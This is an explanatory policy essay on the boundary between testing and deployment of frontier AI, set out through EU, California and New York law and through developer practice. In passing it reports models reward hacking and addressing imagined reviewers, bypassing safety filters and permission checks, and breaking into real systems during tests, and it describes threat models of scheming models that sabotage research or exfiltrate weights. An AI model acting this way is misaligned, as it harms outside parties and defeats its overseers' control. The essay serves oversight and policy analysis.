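# The Boundary Between Testing and Deployment for Frontier AI Systems

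## What counts as testing and what counts as deployment

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, together with the software and tools it runs with. A few companies build such systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. These companies, some government institutes and some independent organisations test the systems before customers can use them. An evaluation, or test, is a structured way of finding out what a system can do or how it behaves. Deployment means putting a system to use. It is external when the developer makes the system available to people or organisations outside the company, and internal when the developer uses it for real work within the company.

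Testing and deployment are harder to separate for frontier AI systems than for most products, where testing ends and deployment begins on a known date. Staff often work with a model for weeks while their colleagues are still testing it. Many of these systems also run as agents, which pursue a task over many steps by taking actions such as running code or browsing, so testing them can change things outside the laboratory. People argue about where the boundary lies because laws, company policies and technical precautions all depend on it.

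### From training to release

The history of Claude Mythos Preview gives a fair idea of the usual order of events. In April 2026, Anthropic published the model's system card, which describes its tests and risks and includes some dates.

Anthropic first trained the model on internet text, other datasets and text that other models had generated, then trained it further to behave as an assistant. The company saved copies during training, which it calls snapshots. It also kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which are the filters and training that stop a released model from helping with harmful requests. In February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff saw signs that the model was learning to earn rewards without completing the assigned tasks. It had begun writing notes to a "reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned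 one. The company therefore discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier snapshot.

Early results worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (how far the model behaves as its developer intends) before making it widely available to staff. The company wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. Staff got a first early version on 24 February, about six weeks before the system card came out. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review that precedes internal deployment, so the practice seems to have continued beyond this model.

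Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic decided what to do with it. They looked at cyberattack skills, loss of human control, manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Anthropic then gave the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. In the system card, Anthropic writes that it decided "to release the model to a small number of partners", but a few pages later it explains a changed heading in a footnote by saying that "the model has not been released". Each phrase makes sense in context, but together they suggest that there is no settled view on whether limited partner access counts as testing or deployment.

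General release is the last stage, and it can take more than one form. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations with identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser ones, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. A developer may also publish a model's weights, and then it can't take the model back. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, lists the reversibility of a deployment among the factors that bear on when to test (*Frontier Capability Assessments*, 2025).

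Testing continues after release. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found timetables for tests during training, before deployment and after it. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute proposed testing a released system again whenever its developer changes it significantly, for example by linking it to web search. Such a change can let the same model do things it could not do when it passed its earlier tests.

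### Testing and working in the same week

The stages are less separate than that sequence suggests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the two models in November, lists what they did "during prerelease testing". The first item is helping the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Those engineers would presumably consider this work, even though it happened during testing.

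The September system card has a similar complication. Anthropic presents its contents as "pre-deployment evaluations", but some of the evidence comes from what it calls internal deployment monitoring. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered, that monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. The assessment therefore preceded one kind of deployment but drew on observations from another. Using those observations was proper, and a company that ignored what its own staff had seen would be assessing risk badly. But the card uses "deployment" in two senses, and a reader who misses that will misunderstand what "pre-deployment" means.

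Meta has named the intermediate cases in the most detail. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* distinguishes internal deployment, limited deployment, controlled deployment, closed release and open release. In a controlled deployment, a limited percentage of product users get the model before it becomes broadly available. Meta gives the example of A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different groups and compares the results. A person in one of these groups is both an ordinary user of a Meta product and a test subject.

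Testing can also continue after launch. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, but outside experts who had been testing it since early March continued until late June, according to the blogger miclchen's timeline in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

### Why testers switch safeguards off

Some evaluations keep safeguards on because they measure how a system will behave for customers. Others measure what a model is capable of, such as whether it could carry out a cyberattack. Testers learn little from a refusal in these tests, because the model may be able to do what it refused to do. AISI therefore treats breaking safeguards as an ordinary method for finding underlying capability. Meta typically assesses a version without safety mitigations and uses the result to decide which protections the model needs before deployment. Anthropic also gives cyber evaluators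 models with reduced safeguards so that they can measure capability accurately.

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that a test can rule out misuse only if the testers are better than the attackers at drawing out what a model can do. Access to a version without safety training gives testers an edge, they explain, but testers lose it if an attacker steals the weights.

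The drawback is that a model attempts its most dangerous tasks when it has the fewest internal restraints. Something outside the model therefore has to contain it, usually a sandbox, which is a computing environment built to confine what runs inside it.

### Why a test of an agent can affect the world

In a question-and-answer test, the tester asks a question, the model answers in text, and a person or program grades the answer. Even an alarming answer about breaking into a bank's computers would not harm the bank unless somebody acted on it.

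Agents can use tools, so testing them means having them act as well as answer questions. AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent has to run commands to find a hidden item in a target computer system. Government institutes from several countries made a similar change when they adapted chat-based tests for agents in a joint exercise. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a question beginning "how can I do this" became an instruction, "do this for me". For the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the testers wrote tools that only simulated actions, so an agent could call a tool for sending money without moving any. They accepted some loss of realism to avoid unanticipated effects in the real world, a precaution that tests made up only of questions don't need.

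A system's reach is everything outside its own computing environment that it can affect, including networks, tools, accounts and people. An agent with simulated tools has almost no reach, while one with a live internet connection has a great deal, and its commands affect a stranger's server in the same way whether they come from a product or an experiment. During tests in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and agents in a UK government test acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the UK incident as one of several such incidents across the sector.

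The Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency responsible for cyber security, sorts tests on roughly this basis. Its November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, focuses on higher-risk testing, where a model or agent has access to code execution, tools, credentials or networks, or where testers have reduced or disabled its safeguards. That description does not depend on whether the model is on sale.

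### Three questions that people run together

Much of the disagreement about where testing ends comes from treating three questions as one.

One question is which event triggers legal or policy duties, and different duties can have different triggers. Under Meta's framework, a closed or open release calls for a published report on the model's risks. A controlled deployment calls for a preliminary assessment first if the model is reasonably likely to be more capable in the catastrophic risk areas than earlier models. Internal use has its own regular assessments. So even within one company's policy, no single "deployment" event triggers all the duties, and statutes have their own definitions.

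What systems a test may touch is a separate question of permission and engineering. Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic has asked the organisations that run cyber tests on its pre-release models to use, by default, a sandbox with no internet access, whose only outside connection is to the model. It also asks them to tell the model which targets and actions are in scope. None of this depends on whether the model has customers. Even if a company had no release duties for a model, it would have no right to let the model act on someone else's network.

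A test result reveals less about later use than people tend to assume. Barnett and Thiergart argue that success in a test shows that a system can do at least that much, but failure does not show that the system is incapable, because a better method might have succeeded. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When another team built better supporting software around it, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, but the reasoning does not depend on the model. In its early lessons, AISI likewise judged the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe.

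The system tested may also differ from the system released. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November with a summary by METR (2026), whose observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot. For the previous version, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on what it already knew about trends and earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards that the company applies in production. The released product should be safer than those results suggest, as long as the safeguards hold. New tools can make it less safe, since a customer may connect the model to things that no tester tried.

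Mixing up the three questions leads to bad arguments. The fact that a model was only being tested may mean that release duties didn't apply, but it doesn't excuse the model breaking into someone's computer during the test. Similarly, we learn very little from a sandbox holding throughout a test about how the model will behave once a company connects it to the company's email.

### One model, two jobs

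Suppose a company has trained a model but not released it. One copy, running as an agent with its safeguards off, attempts a network-attack exercise. It works in a sandbox but can download software from one approved server, because the exercise is hard to do without standard programs. Meanwhile, another copy writes code for the company's staff. Which of these is deployment?

Nobody outside the company can use either copy. The coding copy does real work, and its output may end up in systems the company relies on. The copy in the exercise is run only to produce a score, but it has fewer restraints and a narrow connection to a machine outside its sandbox.

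There are four main views of where testing ends and deployment begins. The first is that deployment begins when the developer makes the model available to the public, and everything earlier is development or testing. The second is that it begins when people inside the company start using the model for real work. The third is that the boundary depends on what the system can access, so precautions should depend on its connections and permissions, whatever the company calls the activity. The fourth is that no single line is enough, and developers should assess risk throughout development, from training onwards.

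## The view that deployment begins at public release

On the first of the four views, a company deploys a model only when it releases it to people outside the company, even if staff have relied on the model for months. The idea comes from product safety law, where most of a manufacturer's duties begin when its goods reach the market.

Legislators have put this view most plainly. According to Recital 25 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act, one of the numbered recitals that explain its articles, the Act should not apply to "product-oriented research, testing and development activity" until the resulting system or model goes on the market or into service. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill two US senators introduced in September 2025, defines deployment as releasing a system, or giving access to it, "outside the custody of the developer" (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal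 Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act similarly define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, though both have some rules on internal use.

### The case for drawing the line at release

Outsiders can discover the date of a public release. Once a model is on sale, users report problems, researchers examine it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper, who criticize how little oversight internal use gets, list much the same signals and observe that internal use produces none of them. They also accept that a model can pass gradually from experiment to daily reliance, with no moment that clearly counts as deployment. If a legal duty begins on a date that nobody can identify, regulators will struggle to enforce it, and even a company that wants to comply may not know when to start.

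Release also changes who bears the risk. A developer knows who its employees are, can train them and can quickly withdraw their access to a model. It has much less control over customers. This argument is weaker for agents, because an agent with an internet connection can affect outsiders before it has any customers, as the incidents of 2026 showed.

The argument from research is stronger. A safety team may deliberately train a model to deceive, to find out whether its detection methods work, and a tester may remove a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. Nobody would sell the resulting models, and the duties on products are heavy. The EU Act classes the most capable general-purpose models as having "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, their providers must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure them against theft. If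 every test counted as deployment, a company might have to evaluate a model before it could begin testing it, and would probably test less.

EU legislators followed this reasoning in July 2026 even when they banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. For providers, they limited the ban to placing such systems on the market or putting them into service. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that the ban should not stop providers from developing the general ability to produce images and video. They also leave room for legitimate red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

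### What the EU AI Act covers

The same regulation amended other parts of the AI Act, so older commentaries need checking. In Article 2, on scope, legislators replaced paragraphs 2 and 7 and added a thirteenth. They did not change the research exclusions in paragraphs 6 and 8 or the definitions of "placing on the market" and "putting into service". Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the current text, dated 27 July 2026, from the EU's official database.

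Under Article 2(1)(a), the EU AI Act applies to an AI system once its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. It applies to a general-purpose AI model, a component that developers can build into a system, only once the provider places the model on the market. Much of the argument over internal use depends on this difference.

Under the EU AI Act, placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Putting a system into service means supplying it to a customer for first use, or supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A bank that builds a tool to screen its own job applicants has therefore put it into service without selling it to anyone. The Act is an imperfect example of the release view because it can also apply to a system that is put into service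 without being released.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes from the Act's scope "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Such work must still comply with other applicable EU law, and the exclusion does not cover testing in "real world conditions."

Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act. Such a test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if the provider meets the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60. Article 57 covers "regulatory sandboxes", which are official trial schemes, not computing environments that confine an agent.

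Article 60 permits real-world tests outside those schemes, normally for no more than six months. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, participants can withdraw without giving a reason and have their data deleted, and authorities can inspect the test unannounced. Until July 2026 the article covered high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education. The amendments extended it to systems covered by certain EU product laws, including those on medical devices. These rules would suit a trial of a recruitment tool on real applicants, but they are rather poorly suited to testing an agent in a network-attack exercise.

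### Apollo Research's argument that internal use counts

Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act can already apply to a model that never leaves the company that built it. He wrote the memorandum for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in advanced AI models, and gives four arguments for this conclusion.

The most direct route is "own use". A developer that gives its European staff a coding agent has supplied a system for its own use, and the definition of an AI system doesn't depend on who uses it. The second route is Article 2(1)(b), which covers "deployers" in the EU, meaning anyone who uses a system under their own authority in the course of their work. That could include the Paris office of an American company. The third is Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign companies when people in the EU use a system's output. Pistillo gives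 the example of a company that automates its research abroad and shares the results with European staff. The fourth is to stretch "placing on the market" to include use within the provider's own business. Pistillo doubts that this fits the words' natural meaning, and it would leave little difference between the Act's two triggers.

The "own use" argument is strong for systems. If the Act covers the bank with its recruitment tool, it presumably also covers an AI developer with a coding tool. But this may not matter much, because the Act's most demanding duties on systems concern high-risk uses, and internal coding probably isn't one. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that those duties will not apply before December 2027. The duties that matter most to a frontier developer concern the model, so Pistillo also needs to show that the model is on the market.

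He relies on Recital 97, under which a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools and permissions to do useful work inside a company, and adding those makes it part of a system. On this reading, nearly all serious internal use would bring the model under the Act.

The opposite reading starts from the articles. Article 2(1)(a) mentions general-purpose models only in connection with the market. Article 3(63), which defines such models, excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before market placement. Another sentence in Recital 97, which Pistillo quotes in a footnote, also supports this reading. It says that the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product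 or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights.

Pistillo's argument also relies heavily on Recital 97, and a company's lawyers could object that a recital cannot override an article. He makes that objection himself elsewhere in the memorandum, when he rejects a broad reading of Recital 109. He would presumably answer that Recital 97 only explains what an article means, which the EU's Court of Justice allows recitals to do. That answer is reasonable, but a court might not accept it.

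Pistillo adds that a law excluding internal models would be odd, because it would cover a company's weaker, specialised systems and miss its most capable ones. He is right, but this doesn't show that legislators avoided writing such a law.

The European Commission takes a position between the two. In its FAQ, it counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on its own, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

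For the copy that writes code for staff, the result of the Commission's test depends on what the code is for. The duties on models probably don't apply if the copy maintains a booking page for meeting rooms, but they may if it maintains the service that customers pay for. "Essential" is hard to apply here because engineers could often have done the same work more slowly. Sometimes they couldn't, as with the software migrations that Anthropic's engineers completed with Fable 5.2 before its release. If a product depended on that software, it would be hard to call the use inessential.

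Calling the coding work research would not exempt a general model that the company intends to sell. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a provider has both built and put to use for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and a model intended for sale has other purposes. To work out what would qualify, Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which also treats scientific research differently from product research. That law defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. He suggests that the AI equivalents include models that researchers train to display a particular fault, and models built for studying how neural networks work inside. He admits that scale is an uncertain guide, because some scientific research, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, is very large.

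Apollo Research's summary, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), calls the matter an open question. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* says that interested parties have asked the Commission for clearer guidance on how Articles 2(6) and 2(8) work in practice.

### The test copy, and a test that reaches the internet by mistake

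The copy attempting the network-attack exercise looks like an easier case. The company is testing an unreleased model, and Article 2(8) excludes that. A sandbox seems to be a "simulated environment" even if the agent can download programs from one approved server.

The coding copy complicates this because both copies are the same model. If staff use has already placed the model on the market, as Pistillo's argument implies, then the exercise is no longer a test of that model "prior to" market placement. The exercise agent might still count as a separate system that nobody has put into service, but the duties on the model would apply during the test. The legal position of a test could therefore depend on how staff use another copy of the same model.

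Suppose a misconfigured sandbox lets the agent break into a real company's server. On the more natural reading, the AI Act still doesn't apply, because the accident doesn't count as testing in real-world conditions. Such testing would fall outside the exclusion, but the Act defines it more narrowly than everyday language does. The tester must be trying out the system for its intended purpose and checking that it conforms to the Act. A company measuring attack skills with the safeguards off is doing neither, and it did not mean to leave the simulated environment.

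A regulator might reply that a company should not benefit from its own mistake, and that the exclusion exists for work that stays in the laboratory. Pistillo's comparison with chemicals law gives this some support. He suggests that legislators may regulate scientific research more lightly because controlled conditions limit the harm when something goes wrong, and an agent loose on the internet is not in controlled conditions. But this argument relies on the purpose of the rule, and the wording favours the company.

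Article 2(8) gives no general immunity either. Other EU law still applies to the test, including data protection law if the agent took personal data, and so do national laws against breaking into computers. The company avoids only the AI Act's own requirements, such as the duty to report serious incidents. Kwon and Casper write that this duty, as set out in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, covers a model's entire lifecycle, even if the company never releases the model. They also note that the code applies only to models already within the Act's scope, and the dispute here is about whether this model is.

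The exclusion in Article 2(8) also ends once the model is on the market, so the company could not have relied on it when retesting a model already on sale in the EU. If the company released the model in April, the same break-in, with the same damage, could fall outside the Act in March and under it in May. The release date is a sensible basis for deciding when a company must publish documentation, but a poor one for deciding who should be told about a break-in.

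### Three gaps in the current rules

Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined how far the new laws apply inside companies. They read the EU Act with its code of practice, the California and New York laws, and the federal bill, as these stood in January 2026. On the EU Act they largely follow Pistillo, whom they cite, so their reading does not independently support his.

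The first gap is that the bill's scope is uncertain. Under the federal bill, a developer of advanced AI would have to give officials its code, training data and model weights on request. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that trains a very large model solely to automate its own research. The company would arguably have to cooperate, but the bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a system without complying. Since "deploy" means releasing the system from the developer's custody, the ban would not affect a company that kept its model in-house.

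The second is that companies can change internal systems faster than the rules require anyone to reassess them. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a system in January, then adjusts it daily through February with more training and tools. By March the system may be capable of much more. If the company judged each change minor, it would not have had to disclose any of them before then. The example is hypothetical, but Anthropic saves snapshots throughout training, which makes it easy to believe that models change this often.

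The third is a lack of information. A regulator can demand documents only from a company it knows is covered, and it may have no way to tell whether a company that uses its systems only internally is covered. In the EU, developers must provide the detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. For a model used only internally, officials would mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. The Commission does get some earlier warning, because a provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a training threshold of 10^25 calculations. This notice is less helpful for a model the company plans to keep internal than for one it plans to sell.

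The best argument for the release view is that regulators can see a release. Kwon and Casper's evidence confirms this, but it also shows that a law that attaches duties to whatever is easiest to see gives companies a reason to keep their most capable models where regulators can't see them.

### The burden on ordinary research

Defenders of this view can reply that any wider rule would hamper ordinary research. Kwon and Casper partly agree, writing that a badly drawn boundary could impose compliance costs on legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. They also accept that companies have trade secrets to protect, and that a regulator might leak the evaluation results and model details it holds.

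Their own suggestions show how easily it could happen. One is to base duties on what a system does: whether the organisation relies on its work, whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. The last criterion would catch most serious capability tests, including the network-attack exercise. Another is to limit the total computing power a company uses to run a model. Regulators could check that more easily, but a large, harmless set of tests might exceed the limit while one agent with an administrator's password stayed well below it.

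Kwon and Casper answer that oversight of internal use need not create new burdens, because developers already take the same precautions for the products they sell. This is convincing for a finished model that staff use for a few months before its release, but less so for the dozens of versions that a company may train and discard, or for a system that changes daily. Assessing each version as if it were a product would take up much of the time that safety researchers now spend on testing.

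The objection is weaker against Pistillo's reading of the EU Act, under which the Act does not apply to research and testing until a company puts a system to use. A check at that point can also be fairly quick. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview, for example, took 24 hours.

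## The view that deployment begins with use inside the company

On the second view, a company has deployed a model once its staff rely on it for real work, even if it never sells the model to anyone. People who hold this view think that drawing the line at public release is too late, because a model can do serious harm before it has any customers.

### Harm before release

METR made an early case for this view in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025. At the time, companies and outside evaluators concentrated on testing models before public release. METR compared this with crash-testing cars or checking toys for choking hazards. Those tests make sense because cars and toys mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful model can also endanger people who have never used it, and METR described three ways this could happen before release.

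Someone could steal the model's weights and run it without the developer's safeguards. An employee could misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons, while nobody outside the company knew it existed. A model with goals that its developer didn't intend might also sabotage the company's research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or persuade people to help it.

These dangers don't all support drawing the line in the same place. Weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. METR points out that a company can stop customers or staff from misusing a model by withdrawing their access, but the weights can still be stolen. That is a reason to guard them from training onwards, whoever is using the model. Misuse by employees is a better argument for drawing the line at internal use, because employees can't misuse a model until they have access to it. The danger of a model acting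 against its operators largely supports that line too. METR thought a model could start doing this during training, but it can do far more damage once it has real permissions.

METR considered testing before release necessary but not sufficient. At a minimum, it wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also asked them to monitor their own use of models, disclose their policies and protect whistleblowers better.

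### How internal systems differ from released ones

Three months later, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) made a longer case in the Apollo Research paper *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization" and describe three features that set it apart.

A model used inside the company may have weaker safeguards than one released to customers, because the company can start using it at any stage of its safety training. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so staff have a reason to work without them, and the company has less reason to require them when no customer will see how the model behaves.

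Privileged access means that some people can use the model before anyone outside the company can. This group may be the whole company, a few teams or only the executives. A smaller group contains fewer people who might misuse the model, but also fewer who would notice misuse. Stix and colleagues give the example of an employee who can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request, and tells the model to act in the employee's own interest.

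The last is privileged application, in which a company can give a model jobs that no customer could, especially research on the model's own successors. For that work, the model may need to read the company's code, use its computing power, and write training code that runs without a person checking it.

Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. The first is that a company automates its research with a "scheming" model, one that secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to behave well. Such a model could influence the training of its successors. The second is that a company whose models speed up its own research could gain, unseen by outsiders, enough economic and political power to threaten democratic government. Stix and colleagues mention theft and rogue employees only in footnotes, as important problems outside the scope of their work.

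In 2025 they admitted that much of this was speculative, because companies had disclosed so little. Privileged application is now well documented. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview was "widely used internally" late in its development, and its estimate that the model made staff four times as productive on average. The paper also cites OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to debug the training of new Codex models.

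There is less evidence about safeguards. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. His findings don't show that these safeguards were weaker than the ones protecting customers.

Stix and colleagues also predicted that companies would keep their best models to themselves for longer. A model that can do the work of scarce researchers may be worth more in-house than on sale, and selling it helps competitors. Their main example was GPT-4, which OpenAI had for six months before releasing it. So far the prediction looks doubtful. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, think the internal period has shortened. They cite three weeks of outside safety testing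 for GPT-5, but concede in a footnote that this is only how long METR had access to the model. For Mythos Preview, the period was at least six weeks. Anthropic then withheld the model from general sale, but because of its hacking skills, not to gain a research advantage.

METR points out, as do Stix and colleagues, that other industries have rules that apply long before anything reaches the market. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, for example, must follow safety rules whether or not they sell anything. Regulating internal use would therefore not be unusual. The comparison is less helpful for deciding when the rules should start, because a laboratory knows which microbe it ordered, while a developer often learns what a model can do only by testing and using it.

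### What California and New York require

California and New York both regulate internal use without calling it deployment. The California law, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), puts its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

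Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

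In its framework, the company has to describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use.

New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical on these points. Its current wording comes from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the version legislators passed in 2025. The table shows where the two laws differ. The starting dates are from a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and the codified text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

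| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the summaries | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office accepts |
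| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Registration | Not required | Required, with renewal every two years |

Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Both also keep the summaries confidential, so the public sees a company's general framework but not its assessments of internal use.

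New York's registration rule partly addresses Kwon and Casper's concern that regulators can't tell which companies the rules cover. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a statement. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), registration has opened and the attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

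The two laws cover internal use at companies with large sales, but the revenue threshold leaves a large gap. Stix and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, which says its only product will be a safe superintelligence. A company like that could use very capable models internally for years without selling anything. Unless its affiliates earned enough, neither state would require it to send summaries, and New York would not require it to register.

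The duties are also weak. Neither law defines "extensively". A company must follow the plan it publishes, but Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for that plan.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks this was a mistake. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its own developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Breaking into another company does not in itself involve such deception.

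That part of the definition also excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This makes sense, since testers who provoke deception on purpose would otherwise have to report every successful test. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed. But stricter rules on internal use might not have helped, because the agents were taking a test.

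### What a report on internal use should contain

Delaney and colleagues propose a format intended to fill gaps in the state laws, which would also suit the EU's code of practice. They want each developer to make a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. It should discuss the means, motive and opportunity for two dangers, a model that misbehaves and an employee who misuses it.

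A model's means are its abilities. Evidence of these includes its scores on difficult tests, the share of the company's own programming tasks it can complete, and whether it can hide what it is doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. Training that rewards or penalises this written reasoning can make it a less reliable guide to what the model will do. Delaney and colleagues cite at least two occasions when Anthropic accidentally trained models this way, one of them involving Mythos Preview.

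Evidence about motive comes partly from "honeypots", tests in which a model seems to have a chance to misbehave unobserved. Developers should also list any worrying behaviour during internal use, even if it did no harm. To assess opportunity, Delaney and colleagues ask whether the model can run commands, how much of its code goes into use without human review, what share of known bad actions the monitors catch, and how often they raise false alarms.

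The argument that a model lacks the means to cause harm will probably fail first, because models keep improving. The argument that it lacks the opportunity lasts only as long as the controls do, and a model that is very good at hacking may find gaps in them. In the long run, a safety case will therefore depend mostly on showing that the model lacks a motive. Motive is also the hardest of the three to measure, because a model can pretend to share its developer's aims.

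The report should include how many employees can use each version of the model, including any without safeguards, and how the company vets them and logs what they do. Delaney and colleagues would send this part to regulators in a confidential annex, since it could help a malicious employee. They quote Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, in which the company wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more security than it had achieved.

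They also propose rules for when developers should report. A developer should report on a system that is riskier than anything it has released, because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or has had a new kind of training that makes bad aims harder to rule out. If a change seriously undermines the existing safety case, the developer should send a full update within 14 days. A report every three months would catch small changes that add up, which Kwon and Casper worried about in systems that a company adjusts daily.

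Mythos Preview shows why the 14-day deadline matters. Staff had the model from 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement on 7 April. If a company reports only every three months, as the state laws suggest, six weeks of internal use can begin and end between two summaries. Under the proposal, a regulator would have had a report by about 10 March, four weeks before the announcement, but still after staff started using the model unless the developer chose to send it sooner.

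The standard that Delaney and colleagues set has some tension in it. A system needs a report because it is riskier than the developer's released ones, but the report should argue that using it internally is not meaningfully riskier than what is already publicly available. Presumably the company's internal controls are supposed to make up the difference. If so, the safety case depends heavily on opportunity, and regulators would need enough expertise to judge the controls. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reports are of little use if their recipients can't assess them.

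### What companies said they were doing

In a November 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asked companies about their rules for internal use. OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part.

One question was whether outside safety tests took place before or after broad internal deployment. The institute published answers from three companies. One had finished the tests before broad internal use, and another had finished them afterwards. The third said that all outside tests of hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) took place before broad internal use.

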